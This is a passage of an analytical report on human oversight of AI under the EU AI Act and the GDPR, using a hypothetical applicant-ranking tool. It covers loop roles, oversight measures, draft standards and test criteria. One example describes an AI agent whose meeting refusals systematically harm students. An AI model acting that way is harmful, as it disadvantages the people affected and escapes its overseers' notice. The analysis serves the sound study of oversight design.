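The two laws place their design duties on different organisations. Article 25 of the GDPR binds the employer as controller, while Recital 78 only encourages producers to take data protection into account. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, called this "a serious limitation", as quoted in PANELFIT's *The scope of DPbDD*. Kalsi (2024), in *Still losing the race with technology?*, finds that other GDPR provisions give controllers some indirect influence over design, but doubts that this leads to shared responsibility.

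DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a joint resolution of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, calls for amending the GDPR to extend Article 25 to manufacturers and suppliers of standard products, in line with the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Manufacturers would issue declarations of conformity that their customers could rely on. The authorities argue that this would place responsibility with those who make the basic design decisions, and that customers with no influence over a product should not bear the liability alone. They first proposed such a change in 2019.

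The AI Act fixes this defect for high-risk systems by binding the provider, whether or not a customer asks for a better design. A regulator that finds the recruiter's screen inadequate can deal with one company, the provider, and the correction can reach every employer that uses the tool. The maker of a conventional applicant database without AI still has no design duty under Article 25 of the GDPR.

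The repair also works only if the provider is the organisation that understands the system, which is not always the case. Under Article 25 of the AI Act (unrelated to Article 25 of the GDPR), a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider is then no longer the provider of the modified system, but normally has to cooperate. Schnurr's retailer could therefore acquire the full design duty through a decision by its human resources department, even if it employs no engineers. In other cases it is unclear whether the duty has moved. Schnurr discusses recruiters who rank candidates by hand but use a general-purpose assistant to summarise and compare CVs. If that is enough to make their employer a provider, many organisations have already become providers without knowing it.

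CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. In a shorter paper on machine learning, Almada describes the resulting dilemma. Companies that rent AI services cannot alter the large underlying systems, while the owners of those systems do not know enough about each use to address its risks.

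Placing the duty on the provider does not require an outside check either. Under Article 43, makers of recruitment tools assess their own conformity, without an independent body. Anyone who opens the software can see the stop button, but before sale, the company's own staff may be the only people who have read the red-team records.

### Engineers as interpreters of the law

Both laws leave designers to decide what broad legal phrases mean in software. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the ranking tool. An engineer might decide this means the recruiter must open at least 20 applications before closing the vacancy. Every recruiter at every customer then works under that rule, and the applicant ranked 21st may lose her chance because of it. Almada calls this regulation by design and concludes that it turns designers into rule-makers.

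There are good reasons to give designers this role. As Almada explains in the machine-learning paper, regulators cannot examine every use of AI in depth and often lack the designers' technical knowledge. A binding requirement can also push companies towards methods they would otherwise reject as too complex or expensive. Courts and authorities can still review the result and compare it with guidelines and technical standards. Some scholars add that software applies a rule uniformly and so removes the arbitrariness of individual officials.

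Almada doubts this last argument, because the discretion passes from officials to designers, who are not subject to the procedures that give voters a say in legislation. The designers' choices can also last for decades, because a program applies its designer's original interpretation of a statute until somebody rewrites it, even if a court has since reinterpreted the statute. Almada's example is a hate speech filter, which may become outdated when a society's view of acceptable speech changes. Oversight could become outdated in a similar way, since a screen designed for recruiters who used to rank applicants themselves may not suit later recruiters who have never done so.

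According to Almada, regulation by design works best where people accept the requirement as legitimate, engineers can express it as an if-then rule, and they can change it later. A stop function meets all three conditions. Human attention can't be expressed as an if-then rule, yet Almada considers the oversight duty in Article 14 suitable for regulation by design because there is wide demand for tools that support human control. This reasoning is convincing for the tools. But Almada also warns that designers who cannot fully achieve a goal in code may pursue only the part they can code, which for oversight could mean little more than a stop function.

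Until the European standard on human oversight is finished, each provider interprets Article 14 for itself. The standard will shift much of the interpretation to a committee, which should make it more consistent and expose it to more criticism. But the committee, like the providers, is unelected, and the presumption of conformity could spread its mistakes across the whole market. In *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, Almada (2024) regards technology-neutral legislation in general as delegating the power to determine what the law requires, and urges scholars and policymakers to examine who exercises that power and under what legal constraints.

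Almada would keep regulation by design, and proposes requirements that make systems easier to change, such as modular software and automatic logs. In the ranking tool, the minimum of 20 applications could be a setting separate from the model. If a court or a standard later requires 50, the vendor can change that setting without retraining the model.

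## What counts as human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight without defining it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence the system's operation or effects. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) builds on that paper in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and names three activities: monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. The guidance concentrates on oversight while a system is running, because a person can then still stop an output before it affects anyone.

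Some human work on AI systems is easily mistaken for oversight. People who label CVs to train an applicant-ranking tool, or engineers who improve its accuracy, help to build the tool but do not supervise it. EU law requires online platforms to involve qualified staff in handling complaints about automated removals, so a person may see a case only after the removal. In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto call this human review. They distinguish it from human intervention, which under the GDPR is a backup for when automated decision-making fails, and suggest that the EU consider defining oversight, intervention and review together.

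### In the loop and on the loop

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by the causal role each plays in a decision process. The person in the loop has a constitutive role, because the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. The person on the loop has a corrective role, because the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them.

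An established scale of automation levels places human approval and human veto one step apart. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. But if a recruiter doesn't respond, a level 6 system rejects every candidate it suggested rejecting, while a level 5 system rejects none.

A person's role also depends on the decision. The recruiter is in the loop for invitations, since no applicant gets an interview unless she clicks. She is only on the loop for the rejection of the nurse whom the tool ranked 350th, because the nurse is rejected if the recruiter does nothing. The employer can truthfully say that a human makes every invitation, even though most rejections happen by default.

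Baum and Laux argue that oversight under the AI Act is always a corrective role, and that overseers must be systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor the system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Someone who watches the process and can change it can be an overseer without handling individual decisions, but having to click "approve" on every decision is not enough to make someone an overseer.

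One person can hold both roles, but the roles may conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the tool's assessments. If she can correct it only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, she cannot do both well. Baum and Laux suggest that a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, or that the tool show the manager where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

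Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. An overseer can watch the system live, or check its logs every week and adjust it for the future. She can also set limits before it acts, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. If the employer holds all decisions until a weekly review, Baum and Laux count the review as live oversight with a delay, because the reviewer can still stop each decision before it takes effect.

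*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) favors dropping the loop metaphor for such systems. In a robot, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, forming a loop. A decision about a job applicant has no such return path. The paper warns that the phrase "human in the loop" lets vendors advertise a safeguard without explaining what the person does. The causal definitions address much of this concern because they require vendors to state what happens when the person does nothing.

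### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might therefore think that the article doesn't apply to a decision once one employee has signed it.

The Court of Justice made that position much harder to defend in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. The Court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision by calculating a score, even though a bank then decides about the loan, if the bank "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The factual basis for this, quoted in *CJEU's first ruling on Article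 22 GDPR* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, was that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal.

The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, people subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, and they would lose that right if Article 22 did not apply. The law firm Bristows writes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the Court read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court let the German court decide whether a national exemption permitted the scoring.

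If an employer invites almost nobody outside the top of the ranking, the same reasoning could make the vendor's score an automated decision, even though a recruiter clicks on every invitation. This is an inference, because the ruling concerned credit, but employment is also a contractual relationship and the employer would depend on the score in a similar way.

The EDPS guidance, which states that it offers no legal interpretation, similarly concludes that a process is automated in practice if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to assess suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's assessments. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily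 on its recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, concerns only whether a human was present in the decision chain, whereas Article 14 concerns whether a human was effective as an overseer. SCHUFA narrows this contrast, because the Court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome. The consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) likewise equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. The more durable difference is that enough human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22, but the provider of a high-risk system owes the duties in Article 14 however much the recruiter contributes.

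### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

**Paragraph 1** requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

**Paragraph 2** sets the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, and in particular the risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and cybersecurity. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) observe in *Better together?* that the Act does not name human autonomy as an aim of oversight, although earlier EU ethics guidelines linked the two. A screen that makes the recruiter feel in charge therefore serves the aim of this paragraph only if it also lowers the risk to applicants.

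Paragraph 2 also does not present oversight as a remedy for a bad product. The EDPS is more direct in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which states that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the risks.

Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures depend on the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. An employer that deploys the system must follow the instructions for use, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty clearly extends to complex oversight arrangements. If they are right, a provider could recommend a second reviewer and the employer might never appoint one.

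**Paragraph 4** requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
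- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border authorities are likely users of such systems, so the exception could cover many of the uses the rule applies to.

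The two people required by paragraph 5 are a gate under Baum and Laux's definitions, because the deployer cannot act without their confirmation. Baum and Laux's claim that oversight is corrective therefore fits paragraphs 1 to 4 better than paragraph 5. However, they say that they are proposing a general vocabulary, not interpreting the Act's terms.

### Abilities without a pass mark

Article 14 sets only one number, the two people required by paragraph 5. It does not specify what share of errors an overseer must find or how quickly she must react. Corrêa and colleagues also criticise the lack of provisions on the duration of oversight. Paragraph 4 lists what people must be able to do, so a provider can enable a recruiter to override a ranking even if she never notices one that she should override.

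The provider does not control working conditions at the employer's office, so a fixed detection rate would make it liable for the employer's staffing decisions. But "effectively" in paragraph 1 still requires some level of performance. Sterz and colleagues read it as a minimum threshold, which courts will have to define case by case. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that until the threshold is defined, companies could pass off almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it in hindsight as the best possible one. The draft European standard on oversight may supply some of the missing criteria.

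The five abilities also vary in how precisely they are defined. Sterz and colleagues point out that a stop button is a concrete requirement, while a proper understanding of a system's limitations could mean almost anything. They find the reference to automation bias oddly specific, because exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can impair an overseer just as much. They also note that paragraph 4 does not mention the system's input. A recruiter might correctly interpret a score of 31 out of 100 as a poor match without learning that the tool had read a foreign diploma as a blank field.

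Schwemer and Koivisto go further and criticize the Act for presupposing "almost superhuman capacities" in the people who must monitor, detect, interpret and intervene. The Act requires oversight measures only "as appropriate and proportionate", so not every system needs every measure in full, but this wording also makes it harder for a provider to know when it has done enough.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

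Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, which they also compare with paragraph 4.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Counterpart in Article 14(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Means to change the system or its effects | Override and stop functions |
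| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the remedy | Understanding the system and interpreting its output |
| Self-control | The capacity to choose an action and carry it through, including staying attentive | Override and stop functions, and in part awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risks, with due regard for everyone affected | Almost none |

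Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. They summarise effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

The EDPS guidance describes cases in which people who were formally in charge lacked the causal power, training or self-control to oversee a system. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or even prohibited this, which left their advisers with little causal power. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool's scores for the risk of severe partner violence. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show on her phone when the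 car killed a pedestrian.

Oversight can fail because of the overseers' intentions, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff had the power and knowledge to question the notices, but management targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed them without proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to prevent ineffective oversight by people with conflicting interests, though more satisfying work may make good intentions more likely. Article 14 regulates what the provider enables overseers to do, so an interface could meet every item in paragraph 4 and still be used by staff who don't want to find errors.

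The four conditions are a better checklist than paragraph 4 because they give a reason for including each item, but they do not set a threshold for meeting it. On this account, a recruiter has enough knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, and an inspector still has to determine whether she does. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their terms are vague, but argue that a definition must be vague to fit many contexts. They leave open how much effectiveness is enough.

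### A recruiter who approves everything

Suppose the recruiter has accepted the tool's shortlist for every vacancy this year. She is in the loop for invitations, because none go out without her approval. Whether she oversees the tool depends on why she approved the shortlists.

A recruiter who reviews a tool's ranking of applicants is not an effective overseer if she has only 18 seconds for each applicant and so lacks the knowledge to judge, if her manager has told her not to depart from the ranking and so removed her causal power, or if she has stopped caring. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the decisions may then also count as automated. The provider may still have complied with Article 14 if the tool gave her everything she needed and the employer wasted it.

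But the shortlists may have been good. Baum and Laux point out that a person who watches carefully and has no reason to intervene is still overseeing, because she would have stopped a defective output. Her approval record looks the same as that of a colleague who clicked without reading. An approval rate of 100 per cent is therefore a reason to investigate but proves nothing by itself. Telling the two apart requires finding out what each would do with a bad shortlist, for example by planting a known mistake that a careful reader should catch, called a seeded error.

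### A system too fast for anyone to react

A car that brakes automatically to avoid a collision acts before the driver can assess the situation. The driver may be able to turn the function off, but that doesn't let her correct a particular braking manoeuvre. Sterz and colleagues count it as real control when a worker reflexively hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot injures a colleague. But if a person can override the system only for a split second and cannot react in time, she lacks causal power.

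Baum and Laux conclude that nobody meaningfully oversees emergency braking in real time. A person can still adjust the trigger distance or sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within legal limits, and again after seeing how the car behaves. Baum and Laux count this as anticipatory involvement. They classify choices that nobody can revisit while the system is in service as design rather than oversight. They also require the involvement to concern a particular deployment rather than the product in general, since otherwise every engineer would count as an overseer.

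Such settings alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, which covers oversight during use and intervention in the system's operation. A provider could argue that real-time intervention is not "appropriate" where it would cause the accident that the system exists to prevent. That argument is sound for automatic brakes but much weaker for a tool that sends a rejection the moment an applicant's score falls below a cut-off, because the rejection does not have to be immediate and the vendor can delay it.

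### An AI agent that takes many steps

An AI agent might search for candidates, write to them, arrange interviews and turn people down, all without asking for approval. This is difficult to oversee because the agent works quickly and each step may look fine on its own.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that paragraph 4 presupposes that overseers can follow what a system is doing in real time and halt or reverse its actions, which is hard to achieve with agents. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if somebody can specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent in new situations. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and some actions are irreversible. Effective supervision can also be so demanding that it removes the reason for using an agent.

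Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, agree that reacting to an agent's actions is not enough, and propose doing more of the oversight before it acts. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would gain nothing from the agent if she had to approve every reply, but if she reviewed only the totals, she would discover the pattern after the students had lost their meetings.

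Under the proposal, she first writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It states the purposes of the delegation, what the agent may and may not do, which considerations should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand a matter back to her. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards she compares the records with it and revises it for the next round. An employer could likewise allow a recruiting agent to invite applicants but not reject them, instruct it not to count career breaks against anyone, and have it hand back every application with a qualification it does not recognise.

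Baum and colleagues consider this compatible with Article 14. Records that people can check against the agenda support monitoring and understanding. An agenda that contains reasons as well as rules helps people interpret what the agent did. The power to change the agenda, together with automatic limits and hand-over points, corresponds to the override and stop functions. Their comparison omits automation bias, although a manager who reads a week of tidy logs may trust them as readily as a recruiter trusts a ranked list.

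Gardhouse and colleagues' objection to emergency shutdowns also applies to the hand-over points, since somebody has to foresee which situations should trigger them. Baum and colleagues reply that the agenda need not be complete, because each inspection improves it, and that it can contain general triggers such as high uncertainty or an unfamiliar situation. Improving the agenda after each inspection helps later applicants but not those the agent has already turned away. The general triggers depend on the agent's ability to recognise its own limits. The EDPS guidance warns that automated systems often cannot do this reliably, and that even a system that detects high uncertainty may not hand over control unless its makers have built in a mechanism for it. Oversight in advance is therefore most convincing for harms that the employer can foresee or undo. For a final rejection, requiring a person's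 approval is still safer, though it makes the agent less autonomous.

Agendas and inspection schedules could also become paperwork that gives an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues concede that their safeguards make this illusion easier to identify but do not rule it out. Who must write the agenda is also unsettled. They assign the task mainly to the deployer, but leave open whether writing one could count as a substantial modification that turns the deployer into a provider.

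The two papers are closer in their views of present technology than in their readings of Article 14. Baum and colleagues judge from the record of deployed agents that current systems do not appear to meet the demands of advance oversight. They conclude that if such oversight is necessary for high-risk agents and providers cannot yet make it work, companies should defer those deployments. Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 14 poorly suited to agents and want policymakers to change course. If Baum and colleagues are right, Article 14 can already keep an agent off the market, because a provider that cannot make a high-risk agent open to effective oversight has not met the requirement.

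## Turning the oversight duty into engineering requirements

An engineer cannot build a ranking tool that people can "effectively" oversee until somebody has decided what the overseer should prevent. Safety engineers usually start from a possible harm and treat each safeguard as a way to make it less likely or less severe. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a note from a German technology association, applies this method to Article 14. It classes human oversight as a risk control, which the provider must implement and verify within its risk management system and explain in the instructions for use. The engineer can then replace the question of whether the recruiter is in control with smaller ones: what can go wrong, how she finds out, how long she has to act, and what the software lets her do.

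### The draft European standard

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, takes these questions in a similar order. DIN, the German standards body, published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The full text costs at least €105.20, but the table of contents is free. Its headings show which subjects providers will have to address, though not how strict the requirements are. Older guidance calls this work prEN 18229-1, because oversight once shared a draft with logging and transparency. The current Part 1 covers only logging, as listed in the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) of SIST, the Slovenian standards body.

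The main clause of the oversight draft begins with risk management. Its headings cover identifying risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe, and selecting and documenting measures. A risk scenario describes how a fault leads to harm. For example, a system misreads a nurse's diploma, and the nurse is not offered an interview. The reaction timeframe is presumably the time a person has to act before the harm occurs, which the EDPS guidance calls the critical window.

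The draft has a separate heading for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as emergency braking. Rules for a recruiter who receives more alerts than she can read would fit naturally under another heading, on overload and conflict.

The draft then divides oversight measures into three classes. The headings do not define them, so the descriptions here rely on the terms' ordinary meanings. In retrospective review, a person examines outputs or records afterwards, which suits harms that are reversible or that show only across many cases. In alert-triggered intervention, the system calls a person when a certain condition occurs, which focuses the person's attention on a few cases but leaves out any that do not meet the condition. In continuous monitoring, a person watches throughout the operation, which costs the most and requires the most stamina.

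The headings are most specific where the Act is. Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match in remote biometric identification, and the headings for these systems cover technical measures to block unreviewed outputs, the review interface, and the reviewers' independence and competence. An engineer can build a lock that releases a match only after two separate confirmations. Article 14 sets no such countable condition for a ranking tool, so the provider has to devise one.

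### The Spanish guide and the ISO draft

Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) wrote a free, non-binding guide to Article 14 for use until the European standards are ready. The guide grew out of a pilot in which companies and experts worked through the Act's requirements together.

The guide contains two invented examples. In the first, a system analyses families' requests for public aid and proposes an amount for each. An official checks each proposal against the family's economic and social circumstances and sets the final amount. In the second, a system proposes a patient's next dose of insulin from blood values that a device has collected. A doctor validates or adjusts the dose before the patient fills the pump. AESIA is concerned that a physical fault in the device could produce wrong blood values, and the patient could then take a wrong dose that no doctor had checked.

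Both examples require a person's approval before every action. AESIA recommends this for high-risk systems even when there are many actions. It advises against letting a system act first and relying on people to reverse its actions, because damage to fundamental rights can be hard to undo. Yet the guide also accepts that people often cannot approve every action when volumes are high, and it does not resolve this conflict.

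The conflict matters for the nursing post because a recruiter who has to approve 400 results in two hours cannot examine any of them properly. The European draft appears to be more flexible, since it recognises alerts and retrospective review as measures. A provider could then send her 20 doubtful applications instead of all 400, if its method of choosing them is sound. The insulin example also depends on time, although AESIA sets no reaction timeframe for it. Approval works there because the patient can wait for the doctor. If a pump had to adjust the dose every few minutes overnight, its maker would need to build in automatic limits and an alarm.

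AESIA expects the provider to build the oversight mechanisms, and the deployer to decide how much autonomy the system gets and run acceptance tests to check that the finished system meets its requirements. This division suits a ministry that commissions its own software, but a vendor that sells one ranking tool to 500 employers has to settle most of these matters before it knows who its customers will be.

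The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), went to a twelve-week ballot on 24 November 2025. It offers organisations of every type guidance on human control and monitoring throughout a system's life, and extends an earlier specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. The European draft also contains requirements and, according to DIN, is meant primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer organising its own side of the oversight may therefore find the ISO draft more useful. But an inspector can verify little against guidance, and an ISO document does not by itself create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

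### A specification for the ranking tool

The specification below applies the steps in the European draft to the applicant-ranking tool. The figures are hypothetical, and a real provider would have to justify each one.

| Step | Specification | What the law fixes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | The tool reads a foreign nursing diploma as a blank field and ranks a qualified nurse 350th of 400, so nobody opens her application | The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Which scenarios to list, and in what detail |
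| Time to react | Three working days between the closing date and the first invitations | No specific period | The length of the delay |
| Measure | An alert sends the application to the recruiter, and the tool holds all invitations and rejections until she has decided on it | Measures must match the risk, the autonomy and the context | The class of measure and what triggers it |
| Interface functions | Disregard the score, override it, reverse a rejection, stop the ranking | The overseer must have all four powers | Their form on the screen |
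| Log | The original file, software versions, times of alert and opening, the tool's proposal and the recruiter's decision | The system must automatically record events relevant to risks | Which events, and how much about each |
| Employer's part | A trained recruiter, a deputy, and four hours set aside for alerts | The overseer must have competence, training and authority | Who it is and how much time she gets |
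| Acceptance criterion | Of 200 test CVs with valid foreign diplomas, the tool reads at least 190 correctly or raises an alert | No pass mark | The test, the sample and the threshold |

The scenario has to be narrow, because an engineer cannot derive a function from a statement like "the tool may discriminate", even though the risk is serious. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank and divided such tools into five stages in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. The software extracts information from the CV, encodes it as numbers, scores the applicant and produces a shortlist, and then a recruiter decides. The nurse's diploma is lost at the first stage, and by the time the recruiter sees the list, the only trace of the error is a low score. The alert therefore has to come from the extraction stage, for example whenever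 a CV has an education section but the diploma field is empty.

**Time to react.** The nurse loses her chance when the interview places are filled, which may be days before she receives a rejection, so any review must happen before the first round of invitations. Suppose the recruiter is away on the first of the three days and her deputy opens the alerts only at the end of the second, leaving one day. If he can spare four hours and needs three minutes for each application, he can review 80. If the tool flags 5 per cent of the 400 applications, he can review all 20 in an hour. But if a third of the applicants hold foreign diplomas that the tool has trouble interpreting, and it flags them all, he needs almost seven hours to review about 133 applications. The specification therefore needs a rule for overload. Above 80 alerts, the tool could require the employer to add a reviewer or postpone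 the invitations.

Continuous monitoring would mean checking the extracted data for all 400 applicants, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. A monthly retrospective review would reveal that the tool keeps misreading diplomas from one country, but only after another nurse has been hired. An alert fits into the three days, but it works only if the tool detects that something is missing. If the tool records a foreign nursing degree as a care assistant's certificate, the field is not empty and the tool raises no alert. The provider should therefore add a retrospective review in which an expert reads a random sample of low-ranked applications that raised no alert. This review comes too late for the applicants in the sample, but it shows the provider which alert triggers to add.

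**Interface functions.** The draft has separate headings for disregard, override, reverse and the transition to a safe state, and an engineer should distinguish these functions. In the ranking tool, the recruiter disregards the score by hiding it and assessing the application on its own. She overrides it by entering the diploma by hand, and the tool recalculates the rank. Reversal undoes something that has already taken effect. If the nurse has received a rejection by mistake, the tool must reopen her application and send her a correction. A screen with one editable score field would allow an override but no reversal. In the safe state, the tool stops ranking and sending letters, and lists the applications in order of arrival so that hiring can continue without the ranking. AESIA likewise expects a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for the work the system supports.

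**Logging.** Punzi and colleagues suggest that providers decide whether to log every borderline case, such as a candidate just below the cut-off, or only unusual patterns across many decisions. Neither would catch the nurse's misread diploma, because at 350th she is far from the cut-off and one error hardly moves an average. The tool has to log the failed extraction itself. AESIA wants the log to include both the system's proposed action and the person's final one. The log should also show when somebody opened the alert, because otherwise an auditor cannot distinguish a considered rejection from a click on an application nobody had read. If the tool relies on another company's language model, the log must also include that model's version.

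AESIA and VDE both say the deployer, here the employer, must implement the oversight measures that the provider assigns to it. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the Act imposes no such obligation, the employer could ignore the instruction to set aside four hours. The specification guards against this by building the hold on invitations into the software, where the employer cannot ignore it. However, the hold may lead a manager who wants to fill the post to press the recruiter to clear the alerts quickly, and the software cannot ensure that she reads them.

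The European draft has headings on the conditions for measures that deployers implement and on "limitations on residual risk". These suggest that CEN and CENELEC intend to limit how much risk a provider may pass on to its customers. This limit would matter a great deal for the ranking tool, because without it the provider could respond to almost any fault by telling recruiters to check carefully.

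For the acceptance test, an expert assembles 200 CVs that the developers have never used, all with valid foreign nursing diplomas. The tool succeeds on a CV if it reads it correctly or raises an alert. If it reads 170 correctly and raises alerts on 13 of the others, it has 183 successes and fails the test, and the provider has to correct it before release. Even if the tool passes with 190 successes, its true success rate on similar CVs could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 97 per cent.

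The criterion must also rule out two easy ways of passing. A provider could take most of the CVs from two countries whose diplomas the tool handles well, so the specification could require ten CVs from each of 20 countries and at least eight successes for each country. A tool that raised an alert on every application would score 200 out of 200, so the specification must also cap the number of alerts, for instance at 80 for a typical pool of 400 applicants.

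The provider can run this test without knowing how the model works. Punzi and colleagues warn that companies building on closed models often lack the technical information they need to demonstrate compliance, and that a supplier's update can change the scores. The provider can repeat the test with the same 200 CVs after every such update. The test shows only that the error reaches the recruiter in time, so a trial with people is needed to find out whether she then corrects it.

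### Who sets the pass mark

A less careful provider could write this criterion instead: "The recruiter can open any application and change its score." Its tool would pass every time, even if the nurse stayed at 350th and nobody opened her file. The criterion resembles a checklist item copied from Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that such checklists could make compliance simple to check but may not meet the Act's broader goal of reducing risks effectively.

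The draft European standard on risk management, published in Slovenia as SIST's *AI Risk Management* (2026), allows such a criterion. It requires providers to set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Both providers could therefore pass verification, one against a demanding requirement and the other against an empty one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts a similar outcome for the Act's accuracy requirement. The harmonised standards will probably support compliance with procedures and leave the key choices to providers, and enforcement agencies will eventually have to judge those choices.

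Existing checks of human oversight also tend not to test how well it performs. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists seven verification activities for human oversight, including confirming that an operator can take control and that the system keeps tamper-evident logs. It classes all seven as controls, meaning checks of processes, documents and safeguards, rather than as tests of performance, although it does class red teaming as a test. AESIA lists 32 documents that can help a provider and a deployer demonstrate oversight. All of them are requirements, manuals, governance models or procedures, and none records how many errors an overseer found.

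Punzi and colleagues go further with a toolkit for recruitment software that breaks the high-risk requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Some questions concern numerical thresholds and how the provider chose them. A provider that has to answer in writing will find it harder to avoid the subject, but it can still choose a poor threshold. The toolkit has not yet undergone user studies in real recruitment.

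Industry professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) also reported that the people who oversee AI may put their company's interests above ethical concerns. The paper criticises the Act for not specifying overseers' qualifications or independence, which lets organisations regulate themselves in ways that may not work. Article 26 requires competence, training and authority but does not specify how much of each. A vendor that sets a lenient criterion and an employer that wants to deploy quickly would have little reason to correct each other.

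There are nevertheless good reasons not to put one number into a general standard. The oversight draft is not specific to any sector, so the same text has to work for insulin doses and job applications. Missing 5 per cent of dangerous doses would be intolerable, but a ranking tool that misreads 5 per cent of foreign diplomas might still treat nurses better than tired recruiters do without it. A longer checklist would not solve the problem either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that somebody can always add another skill for the overseer or another limit on shift length.

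A standard can make bad criteria much harder to defend without setting the threshold itself. It can require the provider to fix the threshold before the test, state which result would count as a failure, and give evidence for the chosen level. The risk management draft appears to move in this direction, with headings on how providers establish and update their criteria, and annexes on fundamental rights and on the objective evidence behind the criteria. The careless provider could not meet these requirements because it could not name any result that would count as a failure. The maker of the ranking tool would have to explain why it accepts ten misses in 200, perhaps by measuring how many foreign diplomas recruiters misjudge on their own.

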